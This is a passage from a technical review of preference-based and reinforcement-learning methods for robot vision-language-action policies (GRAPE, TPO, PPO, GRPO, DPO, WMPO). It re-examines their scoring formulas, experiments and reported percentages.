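$I(\zeta)$ is 1 if the trial succeeded and 0 if it failed. $\log\pi(\zeta)$ is the log-likelihood of the trial, the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gave its actions. Zhang and colleagues took this term from work on self-rewarding models, on the view that both an outside judge and the model's own likelihood should confirm that a trial is good.

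The log-likelihood measures how typical a trial is of the policy, not how good it is. A policy that nearly always grips the cup by the rim will give that grip a high probability. The log-likelihood also favours short trials, since each extra action adds a logarithm that is zero or negative.

### Scoring three cup trials

Suppose the policy has made three attempts at putting the cup on the plate. In trial A, it grips the cup firmly and sets it down in the middle. In trial B, it also succeeds, but it wobbles on the way and leaves the cup near the plate's edge. Trial C is the dropped cup from earlier, where the empty gripper opens above the plate. The numbers below are invented, except for the weights, which Zhang and colleagues report as 0.01 for the log-likelihood, 0.01 for the external score and 2 for success.

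| Trial | Excess cost by stage | External score | Log-likelihood | Success | Full score | Score without success term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean success | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.82 | −60 | 1 | 1.41 | −0.59 |
| B, clumsy success | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.41 | −90 | 1 | 1.10 | −0.90 |
| C, dropped cup | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.74 | −50 | 0 | −0.49 | −0.49 |

The full score ranks A first, B second and C last. Without the success term, the dropped cup ranks first and the clumsy success last, so training the policy on the best and worst trials would teach it to drop the cup.

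Trial C's good external score follows from the example cost functions that Zhang and colleagues print for the task of putting a grape in a black bowl. The comment on the third stage's function reads "Ensure the grape rests in the black bowl", but the code returns the distance between the gripper and the centre of the bowl. The second stage's function has the same mismatch. A robot that lost the grape on the way and opened its gripper over the bowl would get a perfect mark in both stages, and only the success term would record that the grape was missing.

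The weights are a second problem. Zhang and colleagues say they chose them so that the three terms contribute comparably, but the external score never exceeds 1, so with a weight of 0.01 it can add at most 0.01 to the total. In the example, it accounts for 0.004 of the 0.30 gap between A and B. With the printed formula and weights, the stages, keypoints and cost functions could do little more than break ties. The README for their released code recommends adjusting the cost weights and tolerances until the three terms contribute comparably, so the experiments may not have used exactly the printed scaling. Raising the external weight to 1 would not change the order of the three cup trials, with or without the success term.

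### Turning the ranking into training

GRAPE ranks the trials of each task by their full scores and pairs each of the top $m$ with each of the bottom $m$, which gives $m^2$ pairs. In practice, Zhang and colleagues kept only the best and worst of five trials, so each task gave one pair. On the cup task, that pair would be A and C.

One pass of TPO over the pairs then updates the policy. Training uses LoRA, a common method for more efficient training, which changes only a small set of added weights and leaves OpenVLA's original parameters unchanged. The updated policy runs new trials, and the cycle repeats.

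The update uses only the ranking of the trials. Trial A beat trial C by 1.9 points, but a lead of 0.01 would have had the same effect on the loss. The only reward in the loss is the implicit one, so "implicit" describes how GRAPE trains the policy. The ranking comes from an explicit score, and an error in that score goes into the labels, much as an error in a reward model goes into reinforcement learning. The policy cannot optimize the score step by step as it could under PPO, because it trains only on trials that a robot has carried out. But over several rounds, trials that exploit a flaw in the score would keep being ranked higher.

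GRAPE uses very little preference data. On the real robot, Zhang and colleagues sampled 75 trials over 15 tasks and kept 30, which makes 15 pairs. They used 80 trials for the simulator Simpler-Env. For LIBERO, they report a total of 20 trials, although five trials for each of its 40 tasks would come to 200.

Repeating the cycle helped little. In Simpler-Env, average success rose from 29.5% after SFT to 43.1% after one round, then to 44.8% after two and 44.9% after three. The main Simpler-Env results come from the first round. *TGRPO* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes GRAPE as closer to offline training because it collects a large batch of trials before each update, so the policy being trained drifts away from the one that produced the data.

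### Results in simulation and on the robot

Zhang and colleagues compared GRAPE with three baselines. Two were plain SFT policies, OpenVLA and an older open policy called Octo. The third was OpenVLA trained with a step-wise form of DPO, which compares single actions instead of whole trials.

Simpler-Env reproduces real robot setups in simulation. Octo generated the SFT data there, 100 trials of about 29 steps each, so the starting policy was not strong. The tests covered four in-domain tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and 15 variations with new objects, changed sizes or shapes, and reworded instructions. All task success rates are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 trials per task.

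The real robot was a Franka arm. The SFT data consisted of 220 recordings of picking and placing, 50 of pressing buttons and 50 of knocking things over. Each policy then attempted 30 tasks ten times, or 300 trials in all, with the objects in the same starting positions for every policy.

| Test | SFT | Step-wise DPO | GRAPE | Gain over SFT, points | Gain over SFT, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
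| **Simpler-Env** | | | | | |
| In-domain | 28.0% | 32.0% | 43.0% | 15.0 | 54% |
| New objects | 32.7% | 34.7% | 40.7% | 8.0 | 24% |
| Changed sizes or shapes | 29.5% | 33.8% | 41.8% | 12.3 | 42% |
| Reworded instructions | 28.0% | 34.5% | 47.0% | 19.0 | 68% |
| Average of the four | 29.5% | 33.7% | 43.1% | 13.6 | 46% |
| **Real robot** | | | | | |
| In-domain | 45.0% | 50.0% | 67.5% | 22.5 | 50% |
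| New backgrounds and clutter | 35.0% | 42.5% | 55.0% | 20.0 | 57% |
| New objects | 25.0% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 27.5 | 110% |
| Other actions | 24.3% | 30.0% | 35.7% | 11.4 | 47% |
| Reworded instructions | 45.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 5.0 | 11% |
| Left and right | 20.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 26.7 | 133% |
| All 300 trials | 32.3% | 39.3% | 50.3% | 18.0 | 56% |

Octo after SFT succeeded in 18.6% of cases in Simpler-Env and 5.7% on the robot.

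GRAPE came first in every row, and its overall lead on the robot is too large to attribute to luck in the trials. It succeeded 151 times, compared with 97 for SFT and 118 for step-wise DPO. Results on single tasks are less reliable, because two policies that each succeed half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of ten-trial comparisons. GRAPE did worse than SFT on a few tasks. Against a new background, it placed the banana once in ten attempts, while SFT did so twice. On one reworded task, stacking a carrot on blue plates, GRAPE succeeded six times and SFT eight.

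Rewording the instructions gave GRAPE its largest gain in simulation and its smallest on the robot, where it grasped the object in 55% of trials, against 65% for SFT. The simulated gain is probably weak evidence of better language understanding, because the rewording did not hurt the SFT policy, which scored 28% with both the original and the reworded instructions. New objects and changed shapes did not lower its average either. The "generalisation" tests in Simpler-Env were therefore no harder for the baseline than the in-domain tasks, and GRAPE's gains there look like a general improvement in handling objects.

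On the robot, both policies did worse under the new conditions. SFT's success rate fell from 45% on the in-domain tasks to 30% on the other 26, and GRAPE's fell from 67.5% to 48%. GRAPE did much better on both sets, but it kept about the same share of its in-domain success as SFT did (71% against 68%). These figures show that GRAPE is the better policy, but they are weaker evidence that preference training helps especially with new conditions.

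It is also unclear how new some of the test tasks were. The preference data covered 15 robot tasks, but only four of the tested tasks count as in-domain. Three of the 15 involved pressing buttons and two involved knocking things over, the same numbers as in the "other actions" test. The demonstrations had also covered both kinds of movement. Only two tasks, both towel-folding, fall outside the movements listed for the demonstrations. On these, GRAPE succeeded in 5 of 20 trials, compared with 2 for SFT.

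Zhang and colleagues count all LIBERO tasks as in-domain, so their LIBERO experiments did not test generalisation. Of the four task groups in the table, one varies the layout, one the objects and one the goal, while the fourth has tasks with several steps.

| LIBERO group | SFT | Step-wise DPO | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.5% |
| Object | 87.3% | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| Goal | 77.4% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
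| Long | 51.8% | 52.6% | 57.2% |
| Average | 74.7% | 76.2% | 80.2% |

The 5.5-point gain depends partly on a low baseline. *V-Link* (2026) reports 76.5% for the same fine-tuned OpenVLA, and *PAPO-VLA* (2026) reports 76%. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues reported only a 2.7-point lead over SFT on LIBERO. Differences of this size can easily be due to chance. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested several modified policies on LIBERO and found that even a rise from 78.0% to 84.7% on the long tasks was not statistically significant.

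### How the headline percentages are put together

The abstract gives GRAPE's improvement as 51.79% on in-domain tasks and 58.20% on unseen ones. Both are relative gains, so a rise of ten percentage points from 20% to 30% would count as a 50% improvement. The same ten-point rise from a lower starting point would give a larger relative gain.

The in-domain number is the mean of two relative gains, 53.6% in Simpler-Env (from 28% to 43%) and 50% on the robot (from 45% to 67.5%). The absolute gains are 15 and 22.5 percentage points.

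The 58.2% relative gain on unseen tasks is the average of two means, 44.6% across three kinds of change in Simpler-Env and 71.7% across five kinds on the robot. Each category counts equally within its own mean, however few trials it contains. The test of left and right had only 30 trials per policy, and GRAPE's eight extra successes there produced a relative gain of 133%. Without that category, the robot average would fall to 56%.

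A third figure is wrong as described. Zhang and colleagues write that GRAPE beats step-wise DPO by an average of 33.14% across the two simulators, but 33.14% is the sum of the relative gains, which are 27.9% in Simpler-Env and 5.2% in LIBERO. The average is about 16.6%.

### How much comes from success labels alone

GRAPE's score is complicated, which raises the question of whether it works better than something simpler. The simplest alternative is to pick a successful trial and a failed one at random and train on that pair. Zhang and colleagues tried this in Simpler-Env, and also removed each term of the score in turn. Their ablation table omits the SFT policy, but the task-by-task results in the appendix give its average as 29.54%, which is the baseline for all the gains.

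| How the pairs were chosen | Average success | Gain over SFT, points |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training (SFT) | 29.54% | |
| Score without the success term | 34.36% | 4.8 |
| Random success paired with random failure | 34.63% | 5.1 |
| Score without the external term | 36.83% | 7.3 |
| Score without the log-likelihood | 38.56% | 9.0 |
| Full score | 43.11% | 13.6 |

Success labels alone account for 5.1 of the 13.6 points gained, or about 38%. The rest came from choosing which trials to pair. For new objects, the labels alone raised success only from 32.7% to 33.0%, while the full score raised it to 40.7%.

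The score without the success term did no better than the random pairs. This fits the invented cup trials, where dropping that term put a failure at the top of the ranking. But the other two terms helped a great deal when the success term was included.

One way the full score can help is by giving the policy a better pair of trials to learn from. With only one pair per task, a random draw may match a clumsy success with a failure that went well until the last moment, and the policy then learns to prefer the clumsy movements. Choosing by the full score tends to pair the cleanest success with the worst failure.

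The other is through sets of trials with no successes. At a success rate of 28%, five attempts all fail about 19% of the time. Random success–failure pairing can't form any pairs from these sets, but the full score can still rank a near miss above a much worse failure. If this happened often, part of the gain came from having more pairs on the hardest tasks.

In the ablation, TPO with random success–failure pairs reached 34.6%, practically the same as the 33.7% for step-wise DPO. Comparing whole trials therefore brought no clear benefit until the pairs were selected by score. GRAPE's 9.4-point lead over step-wise DPO can be attributed to the trajectory-wise loss only if both methods trained on pairs selected in the same way. Zhang and colleagues describe the baseline as using "preferences defined at each step", which doesn't specify how its pairs were selected.

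If every task had 50 independent trials, the difference between two of the averages would have a standard error of roughly 2.3 points. In that case, the gain from the full score is secure, and its lead over random pairs is very probably real. The gain from success labels alone is about two standard errors, and the order of the terms in importance is less certain. This calculation covers only chance variation in the test trials. The table gives one figure for each variant, so it does not show how much the result would change if someone repeated the training with a different draw of trials. With so few pairs, it might change considerably.

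Removing the external term lowered performance by 6.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with its maximum contribution of 0.01 to the score. Either the term had more weight in the experiments than the printed formula allows, or much of the drop was noise from training.

### Variants for safety and efficiency

Because the ranking comes from a formula, changing the formula changes what the policy learns. Zhang and colleagues trained two further versions of GRAPE with the same training method but different formulas. For the safety version, they lowered the tolerance for collision costs, so that a trial lost more of its score if the arm came near an obstacle. For the efficiency version, they lowered the tolerance for path costs.

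| Policy | Robot: collisions | Robot: steps | Robot: success | Simulation: collisions | Simulation: steps | Simulation: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.3% | 142.3 | 34.6% | 66.5% | 72.7 | 27.5% |
| GRAPE, task completion | 38.6% | 131.7 | 58.5% | 59.5% | 70.2 | 42.5% |
| GRAPE, safety | 29.8% | 146.1 | 54.3% | 46.0% | 74.5 | 37.0% |
| GRAPE, efficiency | 58.5% | 125.8 | 51.7% | 57.5% | 64.9 | 38.5% |

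The safety version collided least and the efficiency version took the fewest steps, both on the robot and in simulation. The reductions reported in the abstract, 37.44% for collisions and 11.15% for steps, are again averages of relative changes. Collisions fell by 44% on the robot and 31% in simulation, and steps fell by 12% and 11%.

On the real robot, much of the safety improvement came without any safety objective. GRAPE's ordinary task-completion version cut the collision rate from 53% to 39%, nearly two-thirds of the safety version's reduction, presumably because a steadier policy bumps into fewer things. In simulation, most of the reduction came from the safety objective, which lowered the collision rate by 13.5 points beyond the ordinary version's 7.

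The safety version's success rate was 4 points lower than the task-completion version's on the robot and 5.5 points lower in simulation. It moved more slowly than even the SFT policy, and it still hit something in 30% of robot trials and 46% of simulated ones. The efficiency version collided more often on the robot than the SFT policy did.

The printed example of an efficiency cost is the gripper's distance from its target, divided by a step size of 0.01 and rounded down. This is the completion cost on a different scale, and it does not measure the length of the arm's route. The log-likelihood term, which favours short trials, may have contributed to the saving in steps, but the task-completion version had that term too, so the changed tolerance probably also mattered. The clear differences between the variants are also the best sign that the external score influenced the rankings more than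 its printed weight of 0.01 would allow.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the variants with a single task, in which the robot has to put a white box in a black pot with an obstacle between them. The SFT policy fails. The task-completion version puts the box in the pot but hits the obstacle, and the safety version does so without touching the obstacle. The task-completion costs they print for the grape task have no term for obstacles, so a ranking based on costs like those would not penalise a trial for the collision. The example helps show how the ranking shapes behaviour, but one task cannot establish how reliably the safety version avoids obstacles.

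### The comparisons that are missing

None of these experiments compares an implicit reward with an explicit learned one. A direct test would train a reward model on the same ranked trials and then optimise OpenVLA against it. Hejna and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their own method, using simpler policies. GRAPE's results show that its whole procedure beats SFT and one form of step-wise DPO, but not whether a reward model would have generalised better or worse from the same data.

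The baselines also include no online reinforcement learning. PPO trained on GRAPE's own score would have been the natural control in Simpler-Env. Zhang and colleagues regarded PPO as impractical for VLA policies because it needs many fresh trials and an explicitly defined reward, but GRAPE already includes an explicit score, and fresh trials are easy to run in a simulator. *VLA-RL* (2025) later compared online PPO with GRAPE's published scores on LIBERO, where the two averages differ by only 1.8 points.

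The experiments also omit a simpler baseline that may matter more, which is to add only the successful new trials to the demonstrations and continue ordinary SFT. GRAPE trained on new trials that the SFT policy never had. If the simpler baseline had gained as much as GRAPE, the failed trials would have contributed nothing. The random success–failure pairs do not settle this, because each pair also contains a success. The experiments therefore do not directly test the central claim that the policy learns something from failures.

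Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The ranking needs trials that differ enough, and someone has to tune the tolerances by hand, which takes expertise and may introduce bias. The first limit would matter most for a policy that does the same thing every time. If all five attempts at the cup fail in the same way, the best and worst hardly differ, so the pair carries little information.

OpenVLA is also an older policy. *V-Link* lists several newer ones at 97% to 98% on LIBERO, where a gain of 5.5 points is no longer possible. GRAPE uses the policy's action probabilities in both the ranking and the loss, so a flow-matching policy such as π0.5 would need a workaround in both places.

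## Simulation experiments against reinforcement learning

Researchers have mostly compared training on trajectory preferences with reinforcement learning in simulators, where they can run thousands of new trials. With that many trials, PPO beats TPO by a wide margin. With about a hundred to a thousand, preference training slightly outperforms online GRPO. But in most of these experiments PPO learns from the simulator's own success check, not from a learned reward model, so its lead is weak evidence about such models.

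### PPO, GRPO and TPO on one task

Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on a task much like the cup example. A simulated arm has to put one of 16 objects on a yellow plate, and the positions and the table surface change from trial to trial. The policy is OpenVLA. The released model did poorly on this task, so they first trained it on 140 demonstrations. The reward is sparse, with 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it on the plate.

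PPO trains a value function alongside the policy, here as a small extra output on the same network. The value function predicts the return from each state, and changes in that prediction give each action a provisional grade before the trial ends. If the expected return rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when the gripper closes firmly on the cup, the grip gets most of the credit for that rise. For an action with advantage $A_t$, PPO then maximises

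$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the robot took it. The clipping removes any incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single update.

GRPO has no value function. In its basic form, it runs a group of trials and computes each trial's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the trial's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight trials succeed, every action in the successes gets an advantage of about 1.7 and every action in the failures about −0.6. Like TPO, it evaluates each trial only as a whole.

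PPO performed best, ahead of TPO and every version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues tried, including one in which all trials in a group began from the same state. Each result is based on two training runs. Liu and colleagues plot the comparison but do not tabulate the success rates or state how many preference pairs TPO received.

Liu and colleagues hypothesize two causes for TPO's result, one of which is that the sparse reward makes trials hard to tell apart. A clean placement and a clumsy one receive the same reward, so TPO can learn only that placing the object is better than holding it, and that holding it is better than doing neither. They left out GRAPE's richer score to give all methods the same reward, and in GRAPE's ablation most of the gain disappeared without that score. But PPO learned well from the same sparse reward, so sparseness cannot be the whole reason. PPO has a value function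 to spread the reward over the steps, and it averages over many more trials.

The other explanation is that the recorded trials differ from the situations the policy encounters when it runs. This is plausible, since TPO was trained on a fixed dataset here. However, GRAPE gained little from later rounds of new trials, so collecting new trials a few times would probably not have closed the gap.

A third possibility, which follows from the theory, is that the pairs mixed starting states, so TPO credited the arm's movements for success that was partly due to an easier object position. Liu and colleagues note that contrasting trials from the same starting state are hard to obtain. They could have generated matched pairs in the simulator, though, since they ran GRPO from shared starting states.

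PPO has since beaten GRPO with a newer policy as well. *D-VLA* (2026) compared the two on a similar ManiSkill task in three training systems, starting from the same fine-tuned π0.5 policy. PPO led by 8 to 16 points, with 86.3% against 78.7% in the best system. Both algorithms are online and learned from the simulator's reward, so the choice of algorithm alone can produce a gap of that size.

### What online training adds outside the training conditions

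Liu and colleagues ran their generalisation tests only on PPO and SFT, so the study does not show how well TPO performs under new conditions. The SFT baseline used 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, and adding more did not improve its performance. The table averages the success rates of the individual tests.

| Test conditions | SFT | PPO | Gain, points | Share of training-condition success kept, SFT | Share kept, PPO |
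|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% | 15.7 | | |
| Vision (5 tests) | 64.2% | 76.6% | 12.4 | 82% | 82% |
| Semantics (7 tests) | 54.0% | 72.8% | 18.7 | 69% | 78% |
| Execution (3 tests) | 39.8% | 78.3% | 38.5 | 51% | 83% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that PPO matches SFT on vision, does better on semantics and does much better on execution. They base this on how much of its success rate under training conditions each policy kept. In absolute terms, PPO also succeeded more often than SFT in all five vision tests, which added new table surfaces, moving textures or noise to the image, but by no more than expected from its lead under training conditions.

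PPO, which learned from fresh trials, outperformed SFT in the execution tests. When the simulator moved the object early in the trial, SFT succeeded 28.6% of the time and PPO 74.5%. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, SFT succeeded 33.9% of the time and PPO 79.7%. The motion planner's demonstrations never include a missed grasp, so the SFT policy had no example of a second attempt and carried on towards the plate with an empty gripper. PPO had missed many times during training and had learned to go back and try again. Its training trials also covered a wider part of the workspace and more gripper angles.

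Among the semantic changes, PPO gained most on unfamiliar objects (from 45.3% to 71.4%) and on choosing the right one of two unfamiliar objects (from 29.7% to 57.8%). PPO dropped about 5 points when instructions were reworded, and SFT dropped about 11.

Part of PPO's advantage over SFT came from a weak baseline. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and got a better SFT policy from 2,000 demonstrations by stopping its training early. This policy averaged 62% over the 15 changed conditions, compared with about 55% for the original SFT policy and 77% for PPO. PPO's gain on vision shrank to two points (74% to 76%), but execution still rose from 46% to 82%.

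PPO reached its 77% only after two million simulated steps, or 25,000 trials of 80 steps. Halfway through, it averaged 64% under the changed conditions, just two points above the SFT policy, which was trained without any practice trials.

Poyarkov and colleagues halved the practice PPO needed by penalising it for diverging from the SFT policy. They measured the divergence on observations from PPO's own new trials, which the DPO loss cannot do. They phased the penalty out over the first 300,000 steps, and PPO reached 77% success under changed conditions after one million steps. Keeping the penalty constant gave 75% under changed conditions and lowered success under training conditions from 93% to 86%, so the SFT policy was most useful early in training. Some of these variants were trained only once.

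### Preferences for each stage of a task

If TPO loses because it doesn't identify which part of a trial went wrong, labelling smaller parts of each trial should help. Xu and colleagues tested this in *STARE-VLA* by using fixed geometric rules to divide trials into stages. For pick-and-place, the stages are reach, grasp, transport and place. The grasp stage begins when the gripper is close enough to the object, transport when the object has left the table, and place when the object is near the goal. The rules use object positions taken directly from the simulator.

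Their stage-aware TPO computes a separate margin for each stage and compares a stage only if the robot completed the one before. In the failed cup trial, the arm dropped the cup on the way, so there is no placing stage to compare. The margin for stage $k$ is

$$m_k=\beta\Big[q(\zeta_k^w)-q(\zeta_k^l)+\lambda\big(\ell_k^l-\ell_k^w\big)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the average log-ratio per step and $\ell$ is a cost, such as the gripper's average distance from the cup during the reach. The better trial still provides the better example in every stage, so the printed algorithm pushes down the faultless reach in the failed cup trial. But each stage now has its own loss, and a stage that the policy already orders correctly stops contributing.

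As printed, the cost term reduces training on the stages where the two trials differ most, although Xu and colleagues intend it to concentrate training there. The costs do not depend on the policy, so they only shift the margin. If the better trial also has the lower cost, the shift enlarges the margin, which weakens the update. Unless their code reverses the sign, the benefit probably comes from the division into stages.

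The simulation experiments used OpenVLA and π0.5 on four Simpler-Env tasks and four ManiSkill3 tasks. The ManiSkill3 tasks included contact-heavy ones, such as lifting a peg upright. TPO and stage-aware TPO used 50 preference pairs per task. Stage-aware PPO adds a small reward for progress within each stage to the final reward. The combined pipeline applies SFT, stage-aware TPO and stage-aware PPO in that order. The table gives average success rates.

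| Method | OpenVLA, Simpler-Env | π0.5, Simpler-Env | OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | π0.5, ManiSkill3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.7% | 57.1% | 15.0% | 25.6% |
| TPO | 43.9% | 53.6% | 18.0% | 22.6% |
| Stage-aware TPO | 51.6% | 60.5% | 20.8% | 27.7% |
| Online reinforcement learning (PPO for OpenVLA) | 92.5% | 79.6% | 70.5% | 80.1% |
| Stage-aware PPO | 94.6% | 84.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Combined pipeline | 98.0% | 91.5% | 96.4% | 89.9% |

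Stage labels raised TPO by 3 to 8 points. On Simpler-Env with OpenVLA, more than two-thirds of the gain came from one task, stacking a green block on a yellow one, where success rose from 22.7% to 43.7%. Stacking fails mostly at the grasp and the final placement, the stages that improved most. The same stage rules raised online reinforcement learning by 2 to 23 points, with the largest gains again on stacking and the peg task. Better credit assignment thus helped both methods but left TPO far below PPO.

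The comparison is very uneven. PPO ran for 600,000 steps, or about 10,000 trials on Simpler-Env, while TPO had 100 recorded trials per task. The Simpler-Env pairs also came from Octo, the older policy, rather than the policy being trained. The original GRAPE ranks the policy's own attempts, so the TPO row is not a full test of GRAPE. Xu and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, which slightly inflates every method's results.

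The preference step was still useful as preparation. The combined pipeline beat stage-aware PPO alone by 3 to 7 points in all four columns, though it also had more training. Xu and colleagues write that the pipeline also improves out-of-distribution generalisation, but their tables and plots cover only the training tasks, with varied object positions.

TPO made π0.5 worse than SFT on both benchmarks, possibly because action probabilities are difficult to compute for a flow-matching policy. *CrossVLA* (Liu, 2026) tried a workaround on the same policy. Flow matching trains the network to predict the direction from random noise to the right movement, so a large prediction error can stand in for a low probability. With this substitute, DPO averaged 98.0% on LIBERO, which was 1.15 points above the published SFT scores but the same as Liu's own run of the SFT policy. DPO therefore gave no measurable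 improvement, though the benchmark left almost no room for one.

### The same number of trials for each method

Ten thousand trials are easy to run in a simulator but very hard to run on a robot. In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) therefore gave every method the same small number of trials per task, either 128 or 1,280. Their base policy was OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that outputs chunks of eight actions. They trained it on 300 demonstrations for each of four tasks that require precision in the Mimicgen simulator: putting a pod in a coffee machine, stacking three blocks, assembling three pieces and fitting a square onto a stick.

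The offline method was DPO on pairs of one successful and one failed trial, with the base policy as reference. The online method was GRPO on trials run in the simulator. The third method, WMPO (world-model-based policy optimisation), ran GRPO inside a learned video model. Success rates come from 128 starting states per task.

| Task | Base policy | GRPO, 128 trials | DPO, 128 trials | WMPO, 128 trials | GRPO, 1,280 trials | DPO, 1,280 trials | WMPO, 1,280 trials |
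|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 43.8% | 38.3% | 43.8% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 52.3% | 75.0% |
| Three blocks | 46.9% | 52.3% | 53.9% | 56.3% | 54.7% | 57.0% | 64.1% |
| Three pieces | 19.5% | 17.2% | 23.4% | 37.5% | 20.3% | 26.7% | 46.1% |
| Square | 24.2% | 25.0% | 28.1% | 32.8% | 25.8% | 33.6% | 45.3% |
| Mean | 33.6% | 33.2% | 37.3% | 47.1% | 37.1% | 42.4% | 57.6% |

DPO's average lead over online GRPO was only 4 to 5 points, with a standard error of about 3 from the test trials alone, but DPO led on every task at both budgets. It did better because it can train on the same pairs repeatedly, while GRPO uses each trial once and then discards it. A stable GRPO update takes 64 groups of eight, or 512 trials, so a budget of 1,280 trials allows only one or two updates. A budget of 128 doesn't allow any, so Zhu and colleagues also tried smaller, noisier batches and reported the better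 result.

Other small-budget experiments support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues trained PPO on 30 episodes per LIBERO-Object task, and it reached 86.6%, compared with 86.4% for SFT. Their variant of GRPO reached 91.0%, but they picked its best training run for each task. *CrossVLA* also compares GRPO with DPO on one group of LIBERO tasks, where GRPO did worse at the same compute budget. In that paper, DPO used about 200 pairs per group and raised OpenVLA's average from 62.8% to 73.2%, but the baseline was unusually weak. On the object tasks, the SFT policy scored 56%, compared with a published 88.4%, and DPO raised it only to 76%.

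### Trials imagined by a video model

WMPO beat DPO by 9.8 points with 128 trials and by 15.2 points with 1,280. WMPO with 128 trials also beat DPO with 1,280. Of the methods in these studies, only WMPO gets its reward from a model trained on successes and failures.

Zhu and colleagues use the recorded trials twice. First, they fine-tune a video model, which generates the next eight camera frames from the last four and a chunk of eight actions. They had already trained it on a very large public collection of robot recordings, but most of those show successes. A model trained only on successes cannot generate a convincing failure, so the policy would learn from it that bad actions work. Fine-tuning on the policy's own failed trials corrects this.

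Second, they train a classifier to recognise success in short clips of eight frames. The last clip of each successful trial is a positive example. Earlier clips from those trials and clips from anywhere in the failed trials are negatives. They then run the classifier along a whole trial and count the trial as a success if any clip scores above a threshold. For the cup task, the classifier would have to find a moment when the cup stands on the plate.

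Training then needs no further trials in the simulator. Starting from a recorded first scene, the policy chooses eight actions and the video model generates the result. These steps repeat until the trial ends, and the classifier marks the trial as a success or a failure. GRPO compares eight trials from the same start and skips groups in which all succeeded or all failed.

The classifier reached an F1 score above 0.95 out of 1 on all four tasks. F1 combines the share of claimed successes that are real with the share of real successes that the classifier finds. Zhu and colleagues take this as protection against reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns a high score without doing the task. The score alone doesn't establish that, because a policy in training can reach situations unlike those in the classifier's test data. Success in the simulator itself also rose on every task, which is better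 evidence, because a policy that had mainly learned to exploit the classifier's errors would not have improved there. The video model may be less reliable than the classifier. In one example, the square jams on the stick in reality but slides into place in the generated video. Zhu and colleagues describe such errors as rare.

When the square hit the stick off-centre, the WMPO policy also lifted the square, realigned it and tried again, which no demonstration had shown. The base policy kept pushing until time ran out. Liu and colleagues' PPO policy similarly went back for a missed object.

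Three further tests changed the scene. One placed the stick at a random position within a rectangle, another set the blocks against a grey background, and the third changed the base of the three-piece assembly from red to dark wood.

| Change to the scene | Base policy | GRPO | DPO | WMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New position (square) | 14.1% | 15.6% | 16.4% | 22.3% |
| New background (three blocks) | 46.1% | 47.7% | 34.4% | 50.0% |
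| New texture (three pieces) | 10.9% | 10.9% | 7.8% | 16.4% |
| Mean | 23.7% | 24.7% | 19.5% | 29.6% |

This is the only test in these studies that directly compares how a DPO-type method and a learned explicit reward perform in new conditions, and DPO did worse than no preference training. Most of the shortfall was in the background test. The base policy stacked the blocks about as well against a grey background as it had before. DPO had raised the stacking success rate to 54% or 57% in the familiar scene, depending on the budget, but the rate was only 34% against grey. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DPO had come to rely on incidental visual cues. That could happen if a few hundred pairs differ in some visible detail unrelated to stacking.

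The evidence for this is weak, however. If each figure comes from 128 trials, as in the main test, DPO's 12-point drop from the base policy is about two standard errors, and its differences from the base policy in the other two tests could easily be due to chance. WMPO's lead over DPO, 10 points on average, is better supported. But WMPO also did worse in the new scenes, fitting the square in 22% of trials with the stick moved, compared with 33% or 45% with the stick in its usual place.

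Zhu and colleagues also repeated the cycle of collecting 128 trials and retraining on the block-stacking task. WMPO kept improving but DPO did not, a difference they attribute to unstable DPO training. DPO received new trials from its current policy in each round, so stale data cannot fully explain its failure to keep improving. On a real arm fitting the square onto the stick, the base policy succeeded in 53% of attempts, DPO in 60% and WMPO in 70%, the same order as in simulation. Each policy had only 30 attempts, so WMPO's lead over DPO was three successes.

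### Separating the reward from everything else

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, no method used a learned reward. PPO received the simulator's true reward, and TPO's labels came from that same reward. The experiment therefore compares online with offline training, although PPO also differs in using a value function. PPO would probably do somewhat worse with a learned reward model, which would add its own errors, so its result is best read as an upper limit for that approach. The same applies to Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the rewards and stage boundaries also came from the simulator.

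WMPO learns its reward, but it also differs from DPO in almost every other way. It trains on imagined trials from the current policy, and a single stable GRPO update uses 512 of them, four times as many trials as DPO had in total at the smaller budget. It drops the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Its video model also draws on a huge collection of other robots' recordings, which the DPO policy could not use in this way. Any of these differences could explain WMPO's lead. An extra experiment training DPO on pairs of imagined trials, labelled by the same classifier, would have helped a good deal. If it had matched WMPO, the video model would explain most of the lead.

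An experiment that isolates the effect of the reward's form would have to give both methods the same labels, trials and update rule.

1. Record several hundred trials from one base policy, with repeated attempts from each starting state, and form preference pairs from them.
2. Build two scorers from those pairs. One is a separate reward model that watches the video. The other is a DPO-trained policy, whose log-ratios against the base policy give the implicit reward.
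3. Let each scorer rank the same batch of new, unlabelled trials, and train a fresh copy of the base policy on each ranking with the same TPO loss and the same $\beta$.
4. Test both policies on changes of vision, semantics and execution, with several training runs for each.

Any difference would then come from how well the two scorers score unseen trials. Running PPO on the reward model's scores would show how much the algorithm contributes to the results. Training a copy by SFT on only the successful trials would show whether including the failures helps.

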